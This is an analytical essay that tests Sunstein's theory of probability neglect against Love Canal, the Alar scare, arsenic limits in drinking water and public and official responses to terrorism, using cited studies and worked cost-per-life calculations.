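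The charge of overreaction also depends on whether it refers to the relocation or to Superfund. Moving the 700 families cost at least $3 million, and the state later obtained $15 million in federal help to buy new homes for them. These sums are tiny beside the cost of Superfund, most of which paid for work at other sites, so the danger at Love Canal doesn't determine whether Superfund was worthwhile. Kuran and Sunstein quote the economist Kip Viscusi, who considers the health risk from waste sites almost negligible compared with more fundamental risks. They add that smoking killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and poor diet and lack of exercise about 300,000, while governments spent very little on preventing either. This is a strong argument that the money could have saved more lives elsewhere, but governments can set bad priorities for many reasons besides probability neglect.

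Sunstein also claims, citing a book by Hamilton and Viscusi, that the government still takes little account of the probability of harm when it decides which sites to clean up. In another footnote, however, he says the same pages criticise EPA for looking only at the probability of harm and ignoring how many people live near a site. Looking only at probability would be a serious mistake, but it is almost the opposite of probability neglect.

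### Did the residents ignore the odds?

People can neglect a probability only if they know what it is. At Love Canal, the local health department cited controlled studies that had found no sign of leukaemia or abnormal blood counts, but it did not explain what its figures meant. Lois Gibbs, who led the homeowners' association, recalled that the figures "had no meaning" for residents. One mother of three sick children looked at the sheet of numbers, began to cry and asked whether she was going to die.

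Sunstein takes this as a sign that the figures made fear worse. But the mother was asking about a probability, and nobody gave her an answer she could understand. In the study by Kunreuther and colleagues, comparisons helped people judge the risk from chemical plants, and her neighbours might have been calmer if someone had compared their risk with that of driving or smoking.

Officials also gave residents good reason to think the danger was great. In August 1978 the state health commissioner advised them to stay out of their basements and eat nothing from their gardens, and he sought to temporarily relocate pregnant women and children under two. Gibbs asked what the waste would do to everyone else if it could hurt these women and children. The question was sensible, since a chemical that harms infants may harm adults too, though perhaps less often. She then told the commissioner that leaving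 the others behind would be murder. This comes closer to probability neglect, because it treats a possible harm as a certain one. But Gibbs was also trying to persuade officials to help, which gave her reason to describe the danger in the strongest terms.

### How alarm spreads

Kuran and Sunstein explain the episode as an *availability cascade*. Each expression of alarm makes a danger easier to bring to mind and so seem more plausible, which leads more people to express alarm. People join in partly because they learn from one another and partly because they want approval.

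Learning from others can mislead people even if each of them reasons sensibly. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 5% chance that her street is dangerous, and she treats each worried neighbour as evidence that doubles the odds. After she has met five worried neighbours, the odds rise from 1:19 to 32:19, a probability of about 63%. That would be correct if each neighbour had separate evidence. If all five had read the same newspaper article, she should have doubled the odds only once, which gives a probability of about 10%. Kuran and Sunstein call this kind of learning an *informational cascade*. They stress that joining one is not irrational, since people with little information of their own often do well to follow others.

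In a *reputational cascade*, people say what they think others want to hear. At Love Canal, anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked being accused of joining a cover-up. Governor Hugh Carey was fighting a close election in 1978, and residents shouted at him that he was killing their children. He toned down his statements after scientists cast doubt on the danger, but in 1980 he still sought federal money to rehouse the families. A politician in this position may know the odds but respond to the voters instead, so his decisions are poor evidence that he neglected probability himself.

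Kuran and Sunstein use the term *availability entrepreneurs* for people who try to start or sustain a cascade. Gibbs went door to door with a petition, and her group took a child's and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news.

A cascade fits the record of Love Canal better than probability neglect does. Residents met constantly, compared air readings and passed on frightening stories, while officials and newspapers repeatedly told them the danger was serious. People would come to believe that illness was likely under those conditions. Nothing in the record shows residents who accepted that illness was very unlikely and demanded evacuation anyway. The two processes could work together, since a coffin on the capitol steps may make death seem more probable and also distract people from asking how probable it is.

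Anger and self-interest could have produced the same demands. Hooker had buried the waste and sold the land for a dollar, so residents had someone to blame. Most of them settled with its parent company for $20 million, and the company later paid $98 million to the state and $129 million to the federal government. Residents also asked for relocation at public expense, and a family that couldn't sell its house would have had good reason to want the state to buy it, whether the chance of illness was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1 million. Zeckhauser and Sunstein list indignation as a separate cause of overreaction to environmental risks, and add that the people who demand action are usually not the ones who pay for it.

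Sunstein describes experiments by Sandman and colleagues that show how hard it is to separate anger from neglect. People reacted the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in 1 million risk. When nuclear waste and radon, a natural radioactive gas, posed the same risk, people felt more threatened by the waste and were more inclined to act. This gap was about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced it to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold difference.

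Sunstein counts these results as evidence of probability neglect. But people can blame an industry for nuclear waste, whereas radon enters houses naturally. Someone who objects to a company endangering her without her consent may object just as strongly to a risk of 1 in 1 million as to one of 1 in 100,000, because she is responding to the wrong she thinks the company has done.

EPA found the same contrast when it compared public and expert opinion in the late 1980s. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, reports that the public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites. EPA's experts did not rate any of these a high concern. They gave high ratings to indoor radon and indoor air pollution, the two health risks that worried the public least. EPA noted that its policies and budget seemed to follow the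 public's ranking. The comparison supports the third step of Sunstein's argument, the link between public concern and policy, but it does not support any particular explanation of the concern.

### Apples and Alar

Nobody announced a clear estimate of the risk at Love Canal, but there were several in the dispute over Alar. Growers sprayed Alar on apples to keep them on the trees longer and make them look better. UDMH, a breakdown product that made up about 1% of Alar, was a carcinogen. In January 1989 the manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year animal study. Kuran and Sunstein report that rats and mice given moderate amounts of Alar did not have more tumours than usual, but rodents given large amounts of UDMH did.

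The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, extrapolated from these results to estimate that 1 in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* then presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones, and called the chemical the most potent carcinogen in the food supply. EPA reviewed the evidence and estimated the risk at 1 in 111,000, which it later lowered to 1 in 250,000.

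NRDC's estimate of 4,700 to 6,200 cancers implies 20 to 26 million exposed children, and the next table applies EPA's risks to the same number of children. The last column assumes that a parent would pay $10 million, if she had it, to prevent a cancer her child would otherwise be certain to get.

| Estimate | Risk to an exposed child | Expected cancers | Worth paying to avoid the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
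| NRDC, 1989 | 1 in 4,200 | 4,700 to 6,200 | $2,400 |
| EPA, 1989 | 1 in 111,000 | 180 to 235 | $90 |
| EPA, later | 1 in 250,000 | 80 to 100 | $40 |

If this parent can replace apples with oranges for an extra $20, she should do so under all three estimates. She would then do the same thing at a risk of 1 in 4,200 as at 1 in 250,000, even though she weighed the probability correctly each time. Because apples are so easy to replace, a fall in apple sales can't show that parents ignored the odds.

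Some people clearly misjudged the danger. One caller asked whether it was safer to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The caller probably believed, mistakenly, that the juice was extremely poisonous. Someone who knew that a child's chance of cancer was 1 in 250,000 and still handled the juice like toxic waste would be a much better example of probability neglect.

Sunstein's main evidence is that EPA's lower estimate did little to reduce the demand for action. The timing makes this hard to interpret. Stores and schools had already removed apples when EPA announced its figure, so the initial alarm can't have been neglect of that number. After the announcement, parents had two estimates that differed by a factor of 26. A parent who trusted both sources equally and averaged their figures would have put the risk at about 1 in 8,100, which would have cut her earlier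 estimate by only about half.

Parents may have moved even less than that. In an experiment by Viscusi that Sunstein describes, people received a high and a low estimate of a risk, one from government and the other from industry. They gave more weight to the high estimate, whichever source it came from. Sunstein thinks this happens because any information about a risk draws attention to the worst case. It seems more natural to say that people came to believe the probability was higher. They may have been wrong, but if they acted on that belief, they were not neglecting probability.

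The experiment also suggests that distrust of industry can't fully explain alarm, because people favoured the high figure even when industry supplied it. With Alar, people may have distrusted EPA for a different reason, since it had allowed the chemical on food.

An organised campaign played a part. NRDC planned to repeat its message through so many outlets that consumers couldn't avoid it, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a group to support the cause. Kuran and Sunstein treat the episode as another cascade, in which officials and politicians hesitated to urge caution about the figures for fear of seeming indifferent to children's health. The campaign explains why alarm spread so far, but doesn't show whether people raised their estimates of the risk or gave those estimates less weight.

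Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in the United States before the end of 1989. Apple growers had asked it to, and Kuran and Sunstein think the company also wanted to avoid the cost of fighting legal proceedings to cancel Alar's approval. Uniroyal and the growers could have acted for these reasons without misjudging the chance of cancer. The growers had to sell apples to frightened customers, whether or not they thought the fear was justified.

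Washington State's apple industry lost at least $125 million in six months, and the US Department of Agriculture set aside $15 million to buy surplus apples. Kuran and Sunstein doubt that the withdrawal would have passed any cost-benefit analysis, but their own figures make this less certain than they suggest. If EPA's later estimate is right and applies to the same 20 to 26 million children, removing Alar prevented 80 to 100 cancers among them. The combined $140 million then comes to about $1.4 million to $1.8 million per cancer prevented. That is much less than the expected cost of EPA's ban on asbestos pipe, which Sunstein reports as $43 million to $76 million for each life saved.

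This calculation leaves out losses in other states and any harm to children who ate less fruit. But some of the growers' losses were gains for people who sold other food, and later groups of children would also have benefited. The losses came mostly from the panic, and a quiet withdrawal would have been much cheaper, as Kuran and Sunstein point out.

More fundamentally, scientists disagreed about whether Alar was dangerous at all. A United Nations panel concluded that it did not cause cancer in mice and posed no danger to people. If so, withdrawing it prevented no harm. In 1998, however, David Rall and Philip Landrigan argued in the *Washington Post* that the original concern rested on solid science. NRDC's figure looks far too high by EPA's later estimate, and the fear it caused was excessive to the same degree, but it is much less clear whether removing Alar from apples was a mistake.

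Large disagreements about risk are common in environmental science. Zeckhauser and Sunstein explain that researchers often give animals very high doses and then extrapolate to the low doses that people receive. One researcher may judge a risk to be 1 in 1 million and another 100 times as high. Regulators also tend to make cautious assumptions at each stage. If three assumptions each double the estimate, the final figure is eight times too high, even though nobody has ignored a probability. Zeckhauser and Sunstein list inflated estimates and simple misperception of the risk as causes of overreaction distinct from probability neglect.

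### Arsenic in drinking water

Official estimates of the danger from arsenic have risen, unlike those for Alar, which fell. Arsenic gets into drinking water from natural deposits, industry and farming. In January 2001, three days before leaving office, the Clinton administration moved to lower the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The Bush administration immediately suspended the change, but it reversed its decision after a public outcry, and the lower limit became law.

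The cost of limiting arsenic in drinking water varied with the size of the water district. Zeckhauser and Sunstein cite an estimate of $0.86 a year per household in the largest districts, with more than a million households, and $163 in those with 101 to 500. They say that academics disagreed about the cost per life saved, which could be high because the risk was low. Sunstein's pricing experiment drew on this dispute, and the larger of its two cancer risks was 1 in 100,000.

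EPA's *Arsenic, Inorganic*, last updated in 1995, implied a larger lifetime risk. It gives a cancer risk of 5 in 100,000 for each microgram of arsenic per litre of drinking water (about one part per billion). A lifetime of drinking water at the old limit would therefore carry a risk of about 1 in 400, and at the new limit about 1 in 2,000. Sunstein reports that EPA's programmes generally accepted risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million, so even the new limit allowed a risk five times the top of that range.

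Scientists were still revising these figures during the dispute. EPA's *Arsenic, Inorganic* records that in 1999 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended updating the cancer assessment. The council reviewed the evidence again in 2001 for the new limit.

The most recent assessment, EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Inorganic Arsenic* (2025), estimates that if 10,000 Americans drank water at the current limit all their lives, arsenic would cause about 8 extra cases of bladder cancer and 10 of lung cancer. The combined risk is about 1 in 560, which is 3.6 times the risk that the 1995 figure implies and about 180 times the larger risk in Sunstein's experiment. If his students took the risk in the experiment to be yearly, the gap is much smaller, since a lifetime risk of 1 in 560 spread over 70 years is about 1 in 39,000 a year.

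EPA's other summary figure, the *slope factor*, converts a daily dose into a lifetime cancer risk. It rose about 21-fold, from 1.5 in 1995 to 31.7 in 2025. But the new factor is a cautious upper bound, whereas the 18 cases in 10,000 are average estimates. An expected-value calculation uses the average, so the 3.6-fold increase is the better guide to whether the stricter limit was worth its cost.

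The table shows what difference the new figures make for a household of 2.5 people whose water contains 15 parts per billion of arsenic before treatment and 10 afterwards. It assumes that the household pays the estimated annual cost for 70 years and that risk rises in proportion to the amount of arsenic. It does not discount future costs or benefits.

| Water district | Cost over 70 years | Cost per cancer prevented, 1995 risk | Cost per cancer prevented, 2025 risk |
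|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | $60 | $96,000 | $27,000 |
| Smallest | $11,400 | $18 million | $5 million |

In the largest districts, the stricter limit is clearly worthwhile under either estimate. In the smallest, a cost of $18 million per cancer is hard to defend, while $5 million is at least arguable. Treating water that started at 50 parts per billion would be much better value, since the same payment would remove eight times as much arsenic. Zeckhauser and Sunstein reasonably conclude that the limit should be stricter in large districts than in small ones, but that is an argument about where the rule should apply. Large districts would still have had good reason to want the stricter limit.

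The benefits also go beyond cancer. EPA now concludes that arsenic causes heart disease and diabetes with enough exposure, and that it probably harms fetal growth and children's mental development. Counting these effects would lower the cost of each case of illness prevented.

The newer figures therefore don't support the claim that the public overreacted to arsenic, except perhaps where a few hundred households share the cost of treating mildly contaminated water. Some toxicologists disagree with EPA's approach and argue that arsenic causes these cancers only above a threshold of around 100 parts per billion. If they are right, lowering the limit from 50 to 10 prevented few cancers or none. But people in 2001 who relied on EPA's published figure had good reason to want a lower limit.

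This doesn't prove that the protesters thought about probability. Many may have been frightened by the word "arsenic" and objected to any amount of it in their water. Others may have been angry that a new administration had suspended a health rule. Zeckhauser and Sunstein do not report what protesters believed the risk to be. The quality of a law is weak evidence of how its supporters reasoned, because people who ignore the odds will sometimes demand a worthwhile law, and people who weigh them carefully but have wrong information will sometimes demand a wasteful one.

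### Telling neglect from belief in a higher risk

Sunstein suggests one way to distinguish probability neglect from the availability heuristic. If people receive information about probability and ignore it, he says, the availability heuristic is less likely to be the cause. This test works only if people believe the information. To identify neglect, we would need a record of what people thought the probability was and how their demands changed when a source they trusted gave them a different figure.

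| Explanation | Does she accept that the risk is low? | What would reduce her demand for action? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability neglect | Yes | Proof that harm is impossible, or a less frightening outcome |
| Informational cascade | No | Evidence that her neighbours were mistaken |
| Reputational cascade | Perhaps, in private | A secret ballot |
| Distrust of officials | No | The same low figure from a source she trusts |
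| Anger at those responsible | Perhaps | An apology, or a natural cause |
| Uncertainty about the risk | She does not know | Better evidence that the risk is low |
| Someone else pays | Perhaps | Having to pay part of the cost |

No such record exists for Love Canal or Alar. Surveys around 1980 found that 80% of Americans wanted prompt federal action on waste sites that might be hazardous, but support for action doesn't show how likely people thought harm was. For Alar, an ideal survey would have asked the same parents, before and after EPA's announcement, how likely apples were to give their child cancer and how much extra they would pay for untreated ones. If their estimates of the risk had fallen by a factor of 26 while the extra amount they would pay stayed the same, probability neglect would be a much stronger explanation than it is now.

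Sunstein's remaining environmental example is the shark scare of summer 2001. American newspapers and magazines reported shark attacks so often that many people demanded, and eventually got, new regulations, though there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased. Anger at a polluter can't explain the demand, because nobody could blame a company for the sharks. But a month of stories about sharks could easily have convinced swimmers that attacks had become common.

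Small towns with natural arsenic in their water would provide a better test. They have no polluter to blame, residents pay for treatment through their own bills, and the risk varies measurably between towns. If one town has 15 parts per billion and another has 45, reducing both to 10 would prevent seven times as many cancers per person in the second town, assuming risk rises in proportion to the amount of arsenic. Researchers could have a trusted local doctor explain the risk, check that residents believed it, and ask each of them privately for the most they would pay for treatment.

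If people in both towns offered nearly the same amount and could afford much more, most of the rival explanations would fail. The researchers would still need to ask about a dull problem for comparison, such as minerals that stain laundry. If residents would pay seven times as much to remove seven times as many stains, but the same amount to prevent seven times as many cancers, fear would be a likely reason why the odds of cancer influenced them so little.

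## Public and official responses to terrorism

Public fear may encourage terrorism, whereas it does not increase a hazard such as arsenic in a town's water. In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) argues that terrorists show a working knowledge of probability neglect, which lets them cause fear out of proportion to the harm people should expect. He adds that the law often responds to this fear with rules that may be unjustified or even counterproductive.

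Suppose a terrorist group exposes each of 300 million people to a 1 in 30 million chance of death, for an expected toll of ten deaths. Someone who values her life at $10 million should pay about 33 cents to avoid the risk, or $100 million across all 300 million people. If the thought of an attack makes everyone willing to pay $20, the total is $6 billion.

Overestimating the risk would have the same effect, since a person who puts her chance of death at 1 in 500,000 should also pay $20. But good evidence that a group can hardly ever carry out an attack should calm people who overestimate the risk, while even such a group can frighten people who neglect probability.

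### Likelihood, blame and budgets

The most direct tests come from McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*. They first asked 60 undergraduates how the US Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Most thought likelihood should matter in principle, with 55% wanting the department to balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences and another 27% wanting it to prevent the likeliest attacks. Only 17% wanted it to prevent the attacks with the worst consequences.

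In one study, 111 Princeton students rated how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent attacks on six landmarks. Blame averaged 3.50 out of 6 if terrorists used a hijacked plane and 2.90 if they used a truck bomb, even though the students later rated terrorists as more likely to attempt a truck bombing (4.70 out of 10) than a plane attack (3.69). Students who thought a type of attack was more likely blamed the government hardly any more for it, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.09. Blame was also no higher among students who read that the attacks would kill 300 people than among those who read that they would kill 50.

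These ratings don't establish probability neglect. The students judged how likely terrorists were to try each attack, not how likely they were to succeed. And because the government screens every airline passenger but cannot search every truck, people may reasonably expect it to do better at stopping hijackers.

The second study tested members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom weigh outcomes by their probabilities for a living. Of the 323 who took part, 293 finished. Some rated how likely each of 14 attacks was, and others rated how much they would blame the government for it. Everyone then rated how much budget priority each attack deserved. On average, a participant's budget priorities correlated at 0.63 with blame ratings but only at 0.23 with likelihood ratings.

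The analysts seem to have given likelihood some weight, although McGraw and colleagues conclude that even they did not spontaneously consider it. Across the 14 attacks, blame alone accounted for 64.4% of the variation in average priorities and likelihood alone for 4.8%, but the two together accounted for 80.1%. Adding likelihood to blame therefore explained about 16 percentage points more of the variation. Among attacks that would attract equal blame, the analysts tended to give higher priority to the more likely ones.

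In the third study, 115 adults from an online panel judged 12 attacks based on government planning scenarios. Budget priority correlated at 0.94 with how severe the attack seemed and at 0.81 with how upsetting it seemed. Its correlation with likelihood was −0.41, which is not statistically significant with only 12 attacks.

Careful weighing could produce much of this pattern, because the scenarios differed so much in severity. The bombing of a chlorine store would kill 17,500 people, while home-made bombs in public places would kill 100. For expected deaths to be equal, the home-made bombs would have to be 175 times as likely, a difference too large to record on a seven-point scale. The better evidence for neglect is that likelihood added almost nothing to the prediction of budget priorities once the researchers accounted for severity and upset. But 12 attacks are too few to rule out a modest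 effect of likelihood.

### When people see which attacks are likeliest

In the fourth study, about half of the 180 adults saw a ranking of the same 12 attacks from most to least likely. They believed the ranking came from experts, but the researchers had based it on the judgments of 20 people from the same online panel. Each participant made one kind of judgment. In the table, a positive correlation means that likelier attacks received higher ratings.

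| Judgment | Correlation with likelihood, ranking hidden | Correlation with likelihood, ranking shown |
|---|---|---|
| Budget priority | −0.03 | 0.67 |
| Blame after an attack | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Severity | −0.45 | 0.07 |
| How upsetting | −0.28 | −0.07 |

People who saw the ranking gave higher budget priority to more likely attacks, but they did not blame the government more for failing to stop those attacks. McGraw and colleagues attribute the lack of effect on blame to *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. If they are right, officials gain little by saying after an attack that nobody could have foreseen it, as President Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, did after September 11.

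The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. Each condition had only about 18 people. The change in the budget correlation was significant only on a one-tailed test, and the difference between budget and blame judgments narrowly missed significance when the researchers analysed individuals. A ranking also gives no probabilities. If the most likely attack had a 10% chance, the least likely could have a 9% chance or a one-in-a-million chance. The study shows that people can take into account which attacks are more likely, which strict neglect would rule out, but it cannot show whether they respond enough to how much more likely those attacks are.

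Participants also read nothing about what the government had done to prevent each attack. The low odds of the attack that succeeded would be a good defence for an official who had spent sensibly on likelier threats, but a poor one for an official who had done nothing. Participants had to assign blame without knowing which was true, so they had little reason to take much notice of the odds.

### Would blame make an official ignore the odds?

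McGraw and colleagues argue that public blame tempts officials to prevent the attacks that would anger people most, even if other attacks are more likely. In *The Dilemma of Counterterrorism Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2011) describes the same choice between what best prevents terrorism and what best avoids blame for it. McGraw and colleagues suggest that blame may explain why the government spends so heavily on airline security. In 2009, the agency that screens air passengers received 14% of the Department of Homeland Security's $50.5 billion budget.

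However, an official who cares only about blame still has reason to consider the odds, because nobody will blame her for an attack that never happens. Suppose she can prevent only one of two attacks, a truck bombing with a 2% chance or a plane attack with a 0.5% chance. Preventing the plane attack would protect her better only if it would draw more than four times as much blame as the truck bombing. In the first study, the plane attack drew roughly 1.2 times as much blame.

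Blame may also distort an official's priorities by making her ignore how many people an attack would kill. If any deadly attack would end her career, she will prefer removing a 2% chance of losing 50 lives to removing a 0.1% chance of losing 100,000. This is a bad choice, because the first risk carries 1 expected death and the second carries 100, but she makes it by considering probability and ignoring severity.

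An official has a better reason to ignore the odds if voters judge her budget before any attack. If they want protection from whatever frightens them most, she may lose her job for prioritizing a likelier but less frightening threat. McGraw and colleagues' fourth study suggests that publishing estimates of likelihood would ease this pressure. The researchers also suggest giving some officials fixed or lifelong appointments, like judges, so that they can accept blame without losing their posts. The studies did not survey policy makers, so the results show what the public might reward, but not how officials respond.

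### How likely people thought an attack was

Surveys after September 11 mostly measured beliefs and worries. In November 2001, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues asked 973 Americans to estimate the chances of five things happening to them within a year because of terrorism (*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, 2003). Among people living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, the average answer was 41.6% for women and 37.4% for men. These averages cover more than the chance of injury, since the list also included losing sleep, travelling less, checking the mail carefully and taking antibiotics for anthrax.

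People who lived further away gave slightly lower estimates of terrorism risks, including the chance of being hurt in an attack. Distance made no clear difference to estimates of routine risks such as catching flu. The effect appeared among men, adults, white people and Republicans but not among women, teenagers and other groups. People who live far from a likely target have good reason to expect less danger, so at least some people adjusted their estimates to their circumstances. The survey didn't test whether they acted on those estimates.

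People can worry about a terrible event even when they think it unlikely. Silverman, Kent and Gelpi (2022), in *Putting Terror in Its Place*, report a June 2017 Gallup poll in which about 45% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. Silverman and colleagues take such answers to mean that people believe they are likely to be victims, and contrast them with a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 3.5 million. The poll is evidence of dread, though, and only perhaps of high risk estimates. It can't show whether people would worry less if the odds were lower.

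In spring 2002, Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed Harvard law students for *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks* (2003), asking how many people foreign terrorists would kill in the next 12 months. The median best estimate was 88. If all the victims were American, the risk would be about 1 in 3 million per person, close to Silverman and colleagues' figure.

The students also named a worst case, a death toll they thought had a 1 in 20 chance of being reached. Excluding four who named tolls above a million, their worst cases averaged about 25,700 deaths and their best estimates about 294. A 1 in 20 chance of at least 25,700 deaths alone adds at least 1,285 to the expected toll, so their best estimates were far too low to be consistent with their worst cases. They may have given the toll they thought most likely instead of the average that the question asked for. Either way, the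 worst case did not dominate their estimates.

People's memories of their past beliefs are less reliable. In the same survey, 43% said the risk of an attack on a plane was higher than they had thought before September 11, while 40% said it was lower. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism*, likewise found that more than half of respondents denied that their estimates had risen, which they consider a memory bias. Researchers who want to know whether a public demand came from probability neglect or from a high estimate of the risk therefore need to ask people at the time.

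### Trading liberty, time and money for security

Viscusi and Zeckhauser also asked the law students whether airports should select passengers for searches by using a profile that included race and national origin, or search everyone and make everyone wait longer. Some students imagined that the profile would select them, and others that it would select only other people.

| Extra wait if everyone is searched | Favour profiling that selects others | Favour profiling that selects them |
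|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 45% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 55% | 52% |
| 60 minutes | 74% | 56% |

In a survey by Viscusi and Zeckhauser, many students were willing to sacrifice other people's liberty to save themselves time. The researchers were surprised that students' support for profiling did not depend on how many people they expected terrorists to kill. The design of the question explains this more simply than probability neglect does. Both policies involved searches, and the question did not indicate that profiling would catch more terrorists, so students who expected many deaths had no clear reason to prefer it.

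On other questions, the students seemed less frightened. Only 36% supported making it easier for the authorities to read mail and email or tap phones secretly to prevent terrorism. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, 91.5% were no more careful with their mail than before. Although anthrax in an envelope is dreadful and easy to picture, nearly all of them treated the chance of receiving it as too small to matter.

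The students also said how much more they would pay per ticket for better airport screening. These questions come closest to varying the stated probability of a terrorist attack.

| Risk of an attack after better screening | Median surcharge | Mean surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Half its current level | $20 | $25 |
| 1 in 1 million per flight | $25 | $38 |
| 1 in 10 million per flight | $27.50 | $53 |
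| Zero | $50 | $69 |

The small difference between the medians for 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million may not be neglect, because the value of the screening depends on the risk beforehand. If a student thought the risk was 1 in 100,000 per flight, the two kinds of screening would remove 90% and 99% of it. The better one would be worth 10% more, which is exactly the difference between the medians. But only 12 students priced the 1 in 1 million risk, so the match may be a coincidence.

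The price of complete safety is harder to justify. For the same student, removing the last 1-in-10-million risk should add about 28 cents to the $27.50, but the median rose by $22.50. People may give even a tiny probability much more weight than zero, or they may want to stop worrying, which Viscusi and Zeckhauser accept as a possible rational explanation. People also paid a premium for complete safety from insect spray, so without a comparison to a less frightening risk, these prices can't show that terrorism makes people especially insensitive to the odds.

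### Driving instead of flying

After September 11, some Americans drove because they were afraid to fly. This increased road deaths, according to a 2004 paper by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer that McGraw and colleagues cite. Choosing the riskier way to travel may reflect probability neglect, or these travellers may just have overestimated the risk of flying.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser calculate that hijackings killed about 7.5 people per billion passengers on flights to, from or within the United States between 1970 and 2000. Including the 266 deaths on the four planes of September 11 raises this to about 30 per billion, or 1 in 33 million. If a long drive carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, its risk is hundreds of times that of hijacking. But a traveller who believed in late 2001 that the hijacking risk was 2,000 times its 1970–2000 level would put it at about 1 in 67,000. Comparing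 the two probabilities correctly would then lead her to drive.

Such an estimate would have been much too high, but not absurd for someone who had just learned that a kind of attack she had never imagined was possible. Viscusi and Zeckhauser write that the hijackings raised assessments of the risk by several orders of magnitude. The road deaths therefore show that fear can do harm, but they don't show whether people ignored the odds. Sunstein and Zeckhauser add that long security checks may also lead people to drive, and a traveller who drives to avoid a queue may not be afraid.

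The response to the Washington sniper attacks of October 2002 has also been described as probability neglect. Some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, which almost certainly increased their risk of death. In their defence, they could not know how long the shootings would continue or where the next one would be.

### Telling people the odds

In an exchange published by Cato Unbound (2009), the political scientist John Mueller asked whether officials who warn of terrorism should add that an American's lifetime chance of being killed by an international terrorist was 1 in 75,000. He didn't know whether the figure would calm people, alarm them or make no difference. Sunstein and Zeckhauser give a reason to doubt that it would calm them, citing research by Alhakami and Slovic that found discussing an unlikely danger made people more concerned about it, even when most of the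 discussion was reassuring.

Silverman and colleagues later tested the idea by giving a national sample of Americans facts about the risk of terrorism relative to other dangers. Fear of terrorism and demand for action against it fell sharply, roughly to their levels before September 11, and were still that low two weeks later. Krause, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect of education in 31 classes at 12 universities. The more people learned about terrorism, the smaller the threat they thought it posed, whether they took a full course or watched a ten-minute video. Control groups showed no such trend.

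Learning that the odds were low reduced people's demand for action, which is strong evidence against the idea that fear of terrorism makes people ignore probability. It seems more likely that many of them did not know how small the risk was or, like the people who rated chemical plants, could not judge it without comparisons.

Silverman and colleagues told people the actual risk of terrorism but did not test different risks, so people could have responded to the information while still responding too little to differences in probability. To measure that sensitivity, researchers would have to give separate groups different yearly risks, such as 1 in 350,000 and 1 in 35 million, and compare what each group would pay for protection.

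### Attackers who adapt

People may also have good reason to distrust a probability based on past attacks, because a single attack can change it greatly and the next one may be unlike any before it. According to Silverman and colleagues, terrorists killed 3,129 Americans in the United States from September 11, 2001 through the end of 2018, all but 240 of them on September 11. The average yearly risk was about 1 in 1.7 million with that day included and about 1 in 22 million without it, a thirteenfold difference.

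Terrorists also adapt to precautions. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of success against planes and an 8% chance against trains, so they attack only planes. New screening then cuts their chance against planes to 2%. Judging by past attacks, the screening seems to reduce their chance of success by eight percentage points. But if they switch to trains, it falls by only two points, from 10% to 8%. The absence of past attacks on trains therefore wouldn't justify leaving them unguarded, nor would the rarity of hijackings under strict screening justify abolishing it.

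Some of the Harvard law students thought planes had become safer because terrorists would turn to other targets, such as water supplies. Another used a vivid example to explain why he thought the risk had stayed the same. He expected the next attack to come after two or three years of planning and involve a suicide attacker spreading Ebola at a basketball game.

Some evidence suggests that attackers adapt to security measures. A study summarised by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, found that attacks on American targets abroad became deadlier after September 2001, even excluding those in Iraq and Afghanistan. The proportion of attacks on other countries' targets that were lethal did not change significantly. The study attributes the increase to American security measures. But American military action may also have given terrorists new reasons to kill Americans,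 which would produce the same result even if they had not adapted to security.

Terrorists adapt, which makes the probability of an attack harder to estimate but not irrelevant. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that more Americans die in car accidents every month than died on September 11. An attack on that scale would have to happen more than once a month for terrorism to be as dangerous to the average American as driving. Someone who fears a nuclear attack might think that level of danger possible, but it is far greater than past attacks suggest.

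Participants in McGraw and colleagues' third study tended to rate more upsetting attacks as less likely but still wanted to prevent them, probably because they would be so much worse. Giving priority to the most upsetting attacks might even help anticipate them if, as Sunstein's theory implies, attackers choose whatever frightens people most. Given their likelihood ratings, the participants do not seem to have reasoned this way.

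### What fear itself costs

Public fear adds to the harm an attack does. Sunstein calls this fear a cost in itself and says it also causes "ripple effects". Suppose an attack with a 1% chance of happening would kill 100 people and frighten travellers into cancelling $10 billion worth of trips. If we count each death as a loss of $10 million and, for simplicity, treat the whole value of the trips as lost, the deaths add $10 million to the expected cost and the cancelled trips add $100 million. Since the total is $110 million, an official who spends $50 million to prevent the attack is weighing its probability properly, although she would seem to be ignoring it if we counted only the deaths.

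Public fear of terrorism depends partly on what governments say and do. In a London School of Economics blog post, Hoffman reports that the colour-coded warnings introduced after September 11 made Americans more nervous but no more vigilant. By contrast, Israel's stock market calmed after targeted killings of members of Palestinian groups' military wings. He argues that people feel safer when they believe a government is reducing terrorists' ability to do harm.

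Sunstein and Zeckhauser suggest that airport screening may reassure people even if it stops few attackers. They compare it to the sound of police horses at night, which calms residents more than a squad car does, though the car may be better at catching criminals. A person who pays for that reassurance may know the odds of an attack.

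## Should regulators discount public fear?

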